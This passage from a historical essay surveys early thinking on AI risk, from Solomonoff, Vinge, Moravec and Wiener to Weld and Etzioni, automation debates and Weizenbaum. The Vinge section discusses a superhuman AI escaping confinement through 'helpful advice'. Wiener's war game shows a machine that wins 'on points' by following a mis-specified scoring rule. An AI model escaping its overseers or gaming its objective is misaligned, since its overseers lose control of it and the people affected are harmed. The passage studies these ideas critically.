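d(ln x)/dt = A c

The first means that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. The second means that the rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years, so Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The explosion occurs because growth depends on c², which takes the community to infinity at a definite time for any positive rate of spending. If growth were proportional to c, the community would grow exponentially but never become infinite. The table shows Solomonoff's results, with R converted into dollars on his assumption that machines equal to the whole community would cost $100 million at the start.

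| R | Spending per year | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | $1 million | 21.51 |

Solving the equation exactly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter, which doesn't affect the argument. With a hundredth of the spending, the infinity takes less than five times as long to arrive.

To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, they would cost $100 million in 2025. The process would start then and, at $10 million a year, reach the infinity in about 2036, if the software was ready. On these figures the community would take more than five years to double, and would reach a hundred times its original size only about six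 weeks before the infinity.

Solomonoff noted that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. He thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling. Past falls had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that undiscovered ones would follow. In an afterthought he wrote that his estimate of the hardware cost might be between 3 and 10 times too low. But he thought he had overestimated the size of the machine needed by at least as much, because the parts of one large mind can cooperate much better than separate scientists.

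The assumption most open to dispute is in the second equation, where every halving of the cost takes the same amount of research as the last. If each halving took at least twice as much research as the one before, the community would grow exponentially at most and would not become infinite in a finite time. Solomonoff had no evidence about this, because the number of researchers had also been changing as costs fell in his own time. The model also leaves out factories and experiments, which more researchers cannot necessarily speed up.

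The paper is a mild warning. Solomonoff worried that people would receive a century's worth of inventions in a single year, when they had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He suggested that machines should explain new technologies, and that people would be foolish to use any they could not understand. He didn't consider whether the machines might have purposes of their own.

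### Vinge and the failure of confinement

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, brought the argument to a symposium in Ohio on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA's Lewis Research Center was a sponsor. A volunteer group at the centre organised the symposium to encourage speculative ideas, according to the published proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). According to NASA, the symposium was about the technologies needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years.

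Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to intelligence greater than a human's:

- Researchers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up".
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

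The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. Vinge predicted from this trend that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years, so he was more specific, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

After that, he argued, superhuman minds would drive progress and create still more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals. He called this point the Singularity because existing models of the world would stop working there. Vinge complained that Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. The complaint is fair to the 1965 paper he quoted, but not to what Good wrote in 1970 or in 1959, when he mentioned extermination. Vinge himself added that such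 a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge gave his critics a reasonable hearing. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines, most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave existing machines short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and the Singularity might never come. He thus usefully told readers what they should expect to see if he was wrong.

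But Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also did not think that people could keep a superhuman machine confined. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued in 1986 that people could use such machines safely by restricting them with rules or physical barriers and examining what they produced.

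Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over several years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. This resembles Good's story about the operators, in which people also let the machine out by following its suggestions. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the more dangerous version.

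The prisoner's advantage is smaller than it sounds. At a ratio of a million to one, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters, so the prisoner would wait years for an answer to a simple question. The prisoner can't learn facts that the masters withhold just by thinking for longer, and the masters can refuse any advice that they can't check. Such caution would get them less out of the machine, and a less careful rival might get more, so the case against confinement depends on competition, as do the cases against rules and bans. Vinge treated competition as a fixed fact of human nature. His only example of a ban on thinking machines comes from the novel *Dune*, and he did not discuss whether countries had ever held back from a useful technology by agreement.

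Vinge had hoped to find a safer route in intelligence amplification, the use of computers and networks to extend human abilities. He thought it would be easier than building an artificial mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. But one of his readers pointed out that it could create a sinister elite, and Vinge conceded that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human nature, so a newly built mind might be kinder.

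Some also disputed Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the Singularity. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one participant argued that people might still predict simple aspects of superhuman behaviour, perhaps by reasoning from selection and evolution, much as ants can predict some of what humans do. Vinge himself made such predictions when he wrote that superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows.

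### Moravec's case for going ahead

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that intelligent machines threatened human existence but still wanted to build them. In a passage from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, he wrote that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. But he concluded that people had very little choice but to build them, because sooner or later an unstoppable virus would evolve, an asteroid would hit the Earth or the sun would expand. He argued that a larger, more diverse and more competent culture could better detect and handle such dangers. Since the largest disasters are also the rarest, he thought a culture that grew fast enough had some chance of surviving forever.

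If asteroid strikes and dying suns are as rare as Moravec assumed, a civilisation can take an extra century to make its machines safe, which undermines his argument for speed. A lethal virus is a better reason to hurry, but fighting one may not require machines that can replace people. Moravec also wrote about the survival of "our culture", which is not the same as the survival of human beings. In a paper for the 1993 symposium, he imagined human minds moving into computers and replacing their parts until they could compete with artificial ones, and he admitted that nobody could still call the result human.

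Moravec and Vinge shared a panel at the symposium, where the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that the designers would not need to understand what they had made, because they could set their tools to generate possible solutions and keep the ones that worked. Moravec pointed to computer vision, where programs that learned their own settings were doing much better than the hand-written programs of the 1970s. Both answers support Good's assumption that people could build an ultraintelligent machine, but they also suggest that the makers might not know what aims their machine had acquired.

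Moravec expected companies to automate themselves completely, from the president to the factory floor, and to pay taxes that would support a retired human race. The companies would keep competing, mostly in space, and people would be "out of the game". The virtual-reality pioneer Myron Krueger asked why machines should compete at all. He suspected they would cooperate, and would stagnate unless someone programmed them to compete. Vinge answered that the makers of the first successful robots would probably have a motive to make them competitive. At a separate workshop, audience members wondered whether competitive instincts would survive in minds that were practically immortal, and whether a huge collective mind might slow down like a bureaucracy.

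Carol Stoker, a planetary scientist at NASA, asked whether people wanted to build machines that would put them out of business in fifty years. Krueger said that the work had momentum and that people were competing to reach a place Stoker didn't want to go. Moravec thought that the robots would become part of the landscape, and that people could live off their output much as hunter-gatherers lived off the land. Nobody on the panel proposes a safeguard in the published transcript.

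## Machines that follow the wrong goal: Wiener, Samuel and later technical work

Good and Vinge worried about machines far cleverer than people. Norbert Wiener thought a machine could do great harm well before it became that clever, by pursuing exactly the goal its owner had given it. He gave a lecture on the subject in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and the journal *Science* published a version of it the following May.

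### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by disputing the popular claim that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many took this to mean that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and used it to dismiss Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take control. Wiener answered that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them "both effective and dangerous".

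His main example was IBM's program for playing checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing machine gives a numerical weight to each of several factors, such as the pieces it has taken and how freely its own pieces can move. It combines these into a score for each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. A learning machine also periodically reviews its earlier games and works out which weights fit the wins better than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat the man who had written it. Because the machine had set the weights for the factors he chose, he could no longer predict how it would play.

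Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later, but they may do so only after it has finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body. An off switch is therefore not enough, because the operator also needs to know in time that something is going wrong.

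He concluded from this that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better make sure beforehand that its purpose is one "which we really desire". The danger depends on both a wrong purpose and an inability to intervene, since a badly chosen purpose does little damage if people can stop the machine as soon as they notice, and a machine that nobody can stop is safe enough if its purpose is right.

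One of Wiener's own examples shows a machine with the wrong purpose, but not one that acts too fast for people to stop it. He described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The owner could have discovered this in time by checking the warehouse, so the example better illustrates inattention, which may be the more common problem.

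Wiener also argued that science moves so slowly, compared with one person's life, that scientists cannot see where their own work is leading. He called it naive to assume that the faster people adopt new powers, the better. Unlike Turing, he came close to asking people to slow down, though he proposed no rule or institution to make them do so.

### The monkey's paw and the war game

Wiener explained the problem of purpose with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A soldier shows an English family a talisman that grants its owner three wishes. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. The parents wish for their son to come back, and a ghost knocks at the door. They use the last wish to send it away.

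The father specified a goal and left the means open. He did not mention that he wanted his son alive because it never occurred to him that he had to. A machine can find a terrible means without being malicious. If it searches through many ways of reaching a goal and its instructions don't require keeping the son alive, a method that kills him is no worse than any other by those instructions. A sceptic could object that Jacobs rigged the story, since a holy man made the paw to show the folly of defying fate and nobody builds a factory controller for that purpose, but the danger does not depend on the maker's purpose.

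Wiener thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime. Its makers would have to train it on war games, so the rules of the game would define winning. If those rules did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival.

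Suppose a game awards one point for each enemy missile site destroyed and deducts nothing for cities lost at home. A policy that destroys 90 sites and loses every city scores 90, while one that keeps the peace scores 0. A machine that learns from thousands of such games will learn to attack, because that is the correct choice under the scoring rule its makers gave it.

This is a strong argument about what would happen if a country built such a machine, but Wiener had little evidence that any country meant to. When he returned to the subject in 1964, he wrote only that he knew nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia and the United States were toying with the idea.

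### What the books add

Wiener had held the central idea for at least ten years. In a 1949 draft article for *The New York Times*, which the editor rejected, he predicted that machines would do what people ask, "and not what we ought to ask them to do". The draft is quoted in Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old scares over technology.

Wiener's 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, is mostly about a different danger, in which the machine does what its owner wants and the owner wants power over other people. In a passage that Müller quotes, Wiener added that political leaders might control people without the machines, through political techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if they had been designed mechanically. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Pinker approvingly quotes Wiener's remark that the danger to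 society comes "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". Solving the problem of the monkey's paw would not remove this danger, because a ruler with a perfectly obedient machine would be no safer for everybody else.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener asked why anyone would hand a dangerous decision to a machine. He blamed what he called gadget worshippers, who admire machines for their speed and obedience. He suspected they also wanted to avoid responsibility by leaving the decision to a device that looks objective and that they don't fully understand.

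Wiener also explained that people usually pursue a goal in stages, comparing each result with what they expected, and can turn back if they dislike where they are heading. They lose that chance if a machine does the comparing and nobody can inspect it until it has finished. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatically steered car unless it had a handle for taking over.

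Engineers of the time relied on "failsafe" devices, which are meant to make a machine's failures harmless. Wiener thought these were necessary, and useful against dangers that people already understood, but of very little value against dangers that nobody had recognised. His own suggestion, made in a discussion of machine translation, was to have an expert translator judge and correct the machine's work, as a schoolteacher corrects pupils, because nobody could write down complete rules for a good translation. This is a sensible way to give a machine a purpose that people can recognise but cannot define. It works when mistakes do little harm and a person can spot them quickly, as in most translation but not in nuclear war.

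### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program that was Wiener's main example, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He thought Wiener was wrong about the program. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

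Samuel's checkers program strongly supports this position. It plays to win because he gave it a way to score moves, and when it learns, its new weights follow from his rule for adjusting them and the games it has played. It might surprise him with a clever move, but it cannot acquire a goal other than winning at checkers, let alone the goal of ruling its owner. If it behaves badly, the cause is somewhere in the instructions, and people can look for it there and correct it. Samuel said that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

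Samuel's dilemma is less decisive than he hoped, because many people would willingly accept the second option, or at least the part about mechanism. Turing had argued in his broadcasts that the brain might well be a machine.

Samuel had a good answer to part of Wiener's paper. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to the educated Greek slaves of Roman masters, and claimed that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before any Roman bought him, and a machine has no such past. Wiener gave no argument that intelligence alone would give a machine wishes that conflict with its owner's. He also gave none for his remark that Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer.

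In both the bottle factory and the war game, the machine does what its instructions require, as Samuel said machines do, and it needs no will of its own. His phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes how the trouble starts. A factory controller told to make as many bottles as possible acquires the subsidiary goals of buying more glass and never shutting down, both of which the owner would have rejected if asked. Wiener's point was that the intention a programmer writes down can differ from the one the programmer has, whereas Samuel treated them as the same.

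Samuel could have replied that this makes the danger an ordinary programming error, which engineers find by testing, and this would have been a better objection than the one about will. Wiener would presumably have answered that some machines act too fast for anyone to correct them, and that nobody can start a nuclear war to test a machine. So their underlying disagreement was about whether people would be able to test and interrupt the machines they came to depend on, and neither had much evidence about that in 1960.

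Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (1962), he wrote that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had said that the dangers of machines came from human "stupidities and shortcomings", not from "an independent will". Wiener had thus set aside the question of will eight years before Samuel raised it. Samuel quoted the sentence without connecting it to their dispute. He thought that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that the enormous benefits of computers had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified.

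Twenty years of useful computers are some evidence for this, though less than Samuel thought. By his own account, people had mainly used computers to store and process information, and the fully automatic factory was still a long way off. Wiener worried about machines that choose their own means and act before anyone can intervene, and few such machines existed in 1981.

In his 1962 chapter on the social implications of AI, I. J. Good recalled often hearing at conferences that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to do, "except when it goes wrong". He wrote that this had once been useful to tell beginners but had "begun to wear thin". His example was a program that proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. With OA and OB as the equal sides, the program compared triangle AOB with triangle BOA, the same triangle read in the opposite order. The sides and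 the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. Good thought that some such proofs were better than those the programmers would have found themselves.

The program had followed its rules, so the saying was still strictly true, but it was no longer reassuring. Good also suggested that people would tend to call a machine's decision a "judgement" when its designers did not fully understand the logic behind it. By that definition, a machine could make judgements without having a will, and a bad judgement could surprise its programmers as easily as a neat proof.

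### Asimov and Williamson

Science-fiction writers had already tried to put the right purpose into a machine. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A robot must also obey orders, unless they conflict with that law, and protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws. Ranking the laws is a real design idea because it settles what the robot should do when its duties clash, but Asimov did not offer them as an engineering proposal. As Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* points out, the laws did not work perfectly, and their failures gave him material for his books.

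In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", which Astounding Science Fiction published in July 1947, robots follow one short directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". An inventor called Sledge gave it to them with good intentions. The sleek black robots arrive in a small town, offer free trials and tell a salesman of older robots that it is time to discuss closing his business. They carry out the directive by keeping people away from anything that might be dangerous, which leaves people with very little to do, as Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoids by Jack Williamson* observes. When people find this unbearable, the robots operate on their brains to remove the urge to rebel.

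Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that the motto of Williamson's robots makes much the same points as Asimov's laws. The trouble comes from the duty to prevent harm, which has no natural limit, since stairs, kitchen knives, football and unhappiness can all do harm. The robots correctly follow the instruction Sledge gave them, but it leaves out everything else that people value, such as being allowed to take risks. Muehlhauser (2012) treats the story as an early case of what later writers called "perverse instantiation", in which a machine fulfils a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

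An author can show that an instruction is defective by describing one coherent case in which a machine obeys it and the result is terrible, although a story cannot show that such a result is likely. Williamson supplied one such case. Wiener used fairy tales in the same way, and his argument doesn't depend on belief in magic.

### Minsky's afterword

Vinge's *True Names* (1981) is about a hacker whom the government forces to hunt for the Mailman, a mysterious figure quietly taking over its computer systems. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, written for a later edition, Marvin Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing detailed programs. They would express what they wanted through gestures, examples and ordinary descriptions, and other programs would work out how to do it. He expected this to be very convenient and to bring serious risks.

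Minsky raised one of the same risks as Wiener. He warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they expose themselves to accidents, and that they may notice a misunderstanding only when it is too late to turn back. He also cited "The Monkey's Paw."

Minsky raised a deeper risk, that people do not know what they want. He thought they deceive themselves when they believe they merely have trouble putting it into words, because nobody has a pure inner self with clear and consistent wishes. He joked that anyone who met a genie would be tempted to use the first wish to ask what they wanted most. If he was right, Wiener's advice to put in the purpose that people "really desire" is hard to follow, since there may be no such purpose. A person can want both safety and adventure, and Williamson's robots show what happens when a machine is given only one of those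 goals.

Minsky used the term "ultimate risk" only for programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful. He wrote that it would take "but the slightest accident of careless design" for such machines to put their goals ahead of people's. He thus combined Wiener's problem with Good's intelligence explosion, and he explained that people would take the risk to gain power and to save themselves the effort of working out what they wanted. He did not explain why the slightest accident would be enough. His examples were all fictional, including Williamson's robots, the computer HAL and the Mailman. Some errors in a goal are surely harmless, and he gave no way to tell which ones would be fatal.

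### Rules for a software robot

Ten years later, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn the problem into something a program could check. *The First Law of Robotics* gives two examples of obedient machines that do harm. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy road. A "softbot", or software robot, told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, deletes irreplaceable documents. The paper, subtitled "a call to arms", warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

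They considered giving the agent a full model of what people value, with a score for every possible state of the world. That would cover more kinds of harm, but the agent would have to look for the best plan and, in the worst case, examine every possible plan. Requiring it to prove logically that each action was harmless would also take too much computation. They settled for adding two simpler kinds of rule to a planner, a program that builds a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

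Call the state of the world at the start W0, the state after the jth action Wj and the state at the end Wn. C is a condition, such as a file being in compressed form, and G is the goal. The two rules are:

dont-disturb(C): if C is true in W0, it must be true in every Wj

restore(C): if C is true in W0, it must be true in Wn, unless G requires C to be false

The first rule is for safety and may not be broken, even temporarily. The second is for tidiness and lets the agent make a mess as long as it cleans up. Both use the starting state as the standard, so the agent need not repair damage that was already there. This also ensures that the rules never conflict, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

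Dont-disturb also overrides the user's orders, as Asimov's First Law does, while the user's orders override restore. The agent therefore refuses an order it can carry out only by deleting a valuable document, but carries out one that requires leaving a file uncompressed.

For the disk problem, the user gives the agent this rule:

dont-disturb(f is on tape, or f exists on the disk)

Here f stands for any file. The planner's goal is to free some space, and one possible action is to delete a document called paper.tex. Before adding the action to its plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each rule. Deleting paper.tex removes it from the disk, so the action breaks the rule if the document is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs.

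| Repair | When it is available | The case of paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Not available, because paper.tex exists |
| Confront | The effect happens only in some circumstances, which the planner can prevent | Not available, because deleting a file always removes it |
| Evade | The planner can make sure that the effect no longer breaks the rule | Available: copy paper.tex to tape before deleting it |
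| Refuse | Always | Available: drop the action and look for another way to free space |

The agent therefore either backs up the document and then deletes it, or leaves it alone. Each check takes little computation. The number of comparisons grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rules, so 5 effects and 20 conditions need about 100 comparisons. Searching for a safe plan can still take much longer than searching for any plan, and may never finish.

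The restore rule works in two phases. An agent told to print a compressed file first plans to uncompress and print it. It then detects that this plan breaks a rule about keeping files compressed, and adds a step to compress the file again. Because the agent ignores tidiness in the first phase, it can choose a method whose mess it cannot clean up, even when a tidy method is available. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they tried, since most actions on files are easy to reverse.

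This answers part of Wiener's worry about speed. The program checks the plan before it acts, so nobody has to notice the danger in time and switch it off. But the method depends on assumptions that the paper states. The agent must know everything relevant about the starting state, its actions must have fully predictable effects, and nothing except the agent may change the world. Suppose the plan includes emptying a folder, and the user saves a new chapter there while the agent is working. The rule does not protect the chapter, because it was neither on the disk nor on tape at the start. The method is even less suited to war, where an enemy also changes the world.

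Someone also has to think of the rules and write them. A planner in Wiener's factory would stop at a full warehouse only if its owner had thought to add a rule about unsold bottles, and an owner who had thought of that would have little need for Wiener's warning. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to represent harm, and said that their work raised more questions than it answered. They had no good method for harms that are a matter of degree, such as the use of resources. An agent has to use some resources to do anything, but finding the plan that uses the least might again mean examining every plan.

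They had the least to offer on the second half of Asimov's First Law, the duty to prevent harm through inaction. They considered extending the rules to other people, so that the agent would tidy up after a user or stop the user from deleting something valuable. But the agent would not know what the user was trying to do or when they had finished, and they guessed people would find such an agent extremely annoying. In a complicated world, it might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it might be able to prevent.

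## The danger of handing work and decisions to computers

Weld and Etzioni's software robot does harm when it gets its job wrong. Other critics worried about computers that do their jobs well enough for people to rely on them. They thought even a very limited machine could do great damage if it took over work people needed for income, or decisions a person ought to answer for.

### The Triple Revolution

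The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about jobs on 22 March. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the publisher of *Scientific American* and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. The memorandum described revolutions in weapons, human rights and cybernation (computer-directed automation), but was mostly about cybernation.

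The argument starts from the fact that most people need jobs to be able to buy things. Cybernated industry could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, but the workers it displaced could no longer afford them. Factories would then stand idle and lay off more people, so poverty would persist in a country able to supply everybody. The signers concluded that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and that society should guarantee every family an adequate income "as a matter of right". They wanted more cybernation, but with public planning to direct it and government licences to control its speed.

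Their figures were less convincing than their logic. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the post-war average. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent in the 1960s, and they estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, because many had stopped looking. The point about hidden unemployment is a good one, but three years are too few to establish a trend, and output per hour often jumps when an economy recovers from recession, as the American economy did in 1961. High unemployment means only that employers are hiring too few people, which can happen without new machines.

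### The commission's answer

Johnson (1964), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, asked Congress for a commission on automation on 9 March, before the memorandum appeared, so the memorandum did not prompt the official inquiry that followed. He made the request during what the historian McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, calls an "automation panic". The commission's members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and the chairman of IBM, Thomas Watson, who dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them.

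In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the view that a "glut of productivity" was about to make paid work obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by about 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947. Outside farming, the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The commissioners called this a substantial increase but saw no sharp break with the past.

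They blamed unemployment on weak demand, using this rule:

output growth that keeps unemployment steady = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − fall in hours worked

The commissioners concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Output per hour was rising by about 2.8 per cent a year across the economy, including government. The commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 per cent a year, and hours were falling by up to 0.4 per cent a year. Output therefore had to grow by about 4.3 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady, and faster growth would reduce it. Between 1953 and 1960 output had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year and unemployment had risen. Growth then averaged slightly more than 4.5 per cent, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent.

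The best evidence for this is that in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. If machines had made unskilled people unemployable, faster growth should have helped mainly the educated. Spending on the Vietnam War contributed to the boom, but the memorandum's explanation still fails, because employers were hiring the people whom machines had supposedly shut out for good.

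When the report appeared in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 per cent, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). A Government of Canada paper (1979) later said that a "business as usual school" had overwhelmed the "voices of doom". That account is a little unfair to the commissioners, who thought that technical change badly hurt particular people. The number of farmers and farm workers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and many of those who left ended up poor in the cities.

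The commission recommended 500,000 public service jobs, at an initial cost of perhaps $2 billion, and a national computer system to match people with vacancies. It also asked Congress to study a minimum income paid through the tax system. The idea resembled the signers' guaranteed income, but the commissioners' reason was that a productive country could afford it. Three union leaders on the commission complained that the report lacked urgency, and two industry members thought it gave technology too little credit.

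Congress had asked only about the next ten years. The commissioners were fairly confident about that period because major discoveries took about 14 years to reach the market and perhaps 5 more to have a large effect on the economy. Their evidence is therefore strong against the memorandum's account of the early 1960s, but much weaker against its longer-term prediction.

### Horses, people and Nilsson's forecast

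In December 1966 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books argued that the commission had avoided the hardest question, which was how to divide income between people who live by their labour and people who own the machines. The reviewer compared workers to horses. The United States had twenty million horses in 1910, and they were working shorter hours and eating better than before. A commission on horses in 1907 could have forecast full employment from these trends. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived, and no amount of government spending could have saved the horses' jobs, though horses that owned shares would have prospered.

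The comparison with horses shows that growing demand doesn't always protect every kind of worker. But horses did a narrow range of tasks and could not learn others, whereas a displaced farm worker could drive a truck or work in a hospital. The commission's rule holds as long as people can do some useful tasks better or more cheaply than machines. If machines could also learn the new jobs, an employer facing higher demand would buy more machines.

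Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 1984, arguing that AI could greatly reduce the need for human labour. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, lists him among those who had considered a future without poverty, and asks how such a society would distribute wealth without wages and what would replace work in people's lives. Nilsson's argument is stronger than the memorandum's because intelligence is useful in almost every job, including the service jobs that displaced workers had moved into. But it depends on machines with a wide range of abilities, and the expert systems of 1984 each did one narrow task. Few people could have lost their jobs to AI by then, so employment figures could neither support nor refute him.

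### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the usual arguments about jobs missed the computer's most important effects. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) complained that essays on computers typically mentioned unemployment and privacy, promised technical fixes and ended by asking for more research money. He thought people had let technology determine which questions they asked. For example, they asked how to make large data banks safe when, in his view, they should first have asked whether they needed them.

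Weizenbaum's most practical worry was about programs that nobody could explain. Dendral, a chemistry program, and Mathlab, a mathematics program, rested on explicit theories. A user who doubted Mathlab's answer, and had ruled out a programming error, could look up the theory and dispute it. Many programs used by governments and armed forces had no theory to dispute, because teams of programmers had strung together techniques until the program worked. His examples included the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. *The Limits of Computation*, a later essay on his ideas, credits him with foreseeing how hard it would be to contest a computer's decision.

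A program can cause this trouble without being intelligent. *Good Data Going Bad* (Tebbutt, 1984) recounts Weizenbaum's story of the secret American bombing of Cambodia. When the air force entered the coordinates of its targets, a local computer replaced the illegal Cambodian ones with legal targets in Vietnam before sending the details to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's computer then produced summaries showing no illegal raids, and people believed them because they came from a computer. Somebody must have arranged the substitution, and a clerk could have falsified a paper report in the same way, but using a computer made the lie more believable and made it harder to find out who was responsible.

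Weizenbaum also thought that people would find it hard to stop relying on computers. According to an essay published by Edge, he argued in 1976 that society had quickly made the computer essential to its survival in the form the computer had helped to shape. A bank that dismisses its clerks and stops keeping paper records, for example, cannot easily switch its computer off. Such dependence becomes dangerous when nobody understands the system well enough to correct or replace it. Dependence alone is not dangerous, since cities also depend on their water mains. Weizenbaum's argument therefore requires both dependence and this lack of understanding. The lack of understanding was plausible for large military systems but not for every program, since engineers can test and rewrite many of them.

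### Decisions that computers should not make

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not make some decisions even if they could. Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) describes the book as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. *A Computer and Its Man*, a review from the research institute RAND, adds that Weizenbaum opposed certain kinds of research in the book.

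Weizenbaum set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that it would learn about the world through experiences very unlike a human's, so its intelligence would always be alien in some human affairs. This does not by itself show that people should keep decisions in those affairs from computers. An alien intelligence could judge very well how much of a drug to prescribe, and many patients would gladly accept its advice. Weizenbaum also needed the premise that in some relationships people owe each other understanding, and that a correct answer from a machine cannot replace it.

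Weizenbaum's (1976) main example, in *A Response to John McCarthy*, was psychotherapy. He feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. He compared them to surgeons who, after years of seeing patients as things to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He had expressed a broader version of this fear in 1972, when he attacked Herbert Simon's suggestion that a human being, as a behaving system, is "quite simple". He thought that if people accepted that they were machines, they could no longer understand themselves as individuals with values of their own. The comparison with surgeons is not evidence about patients. Researchers could have tested the claim about therapy by asking people how they saw themselves before and after treatment by a computer.

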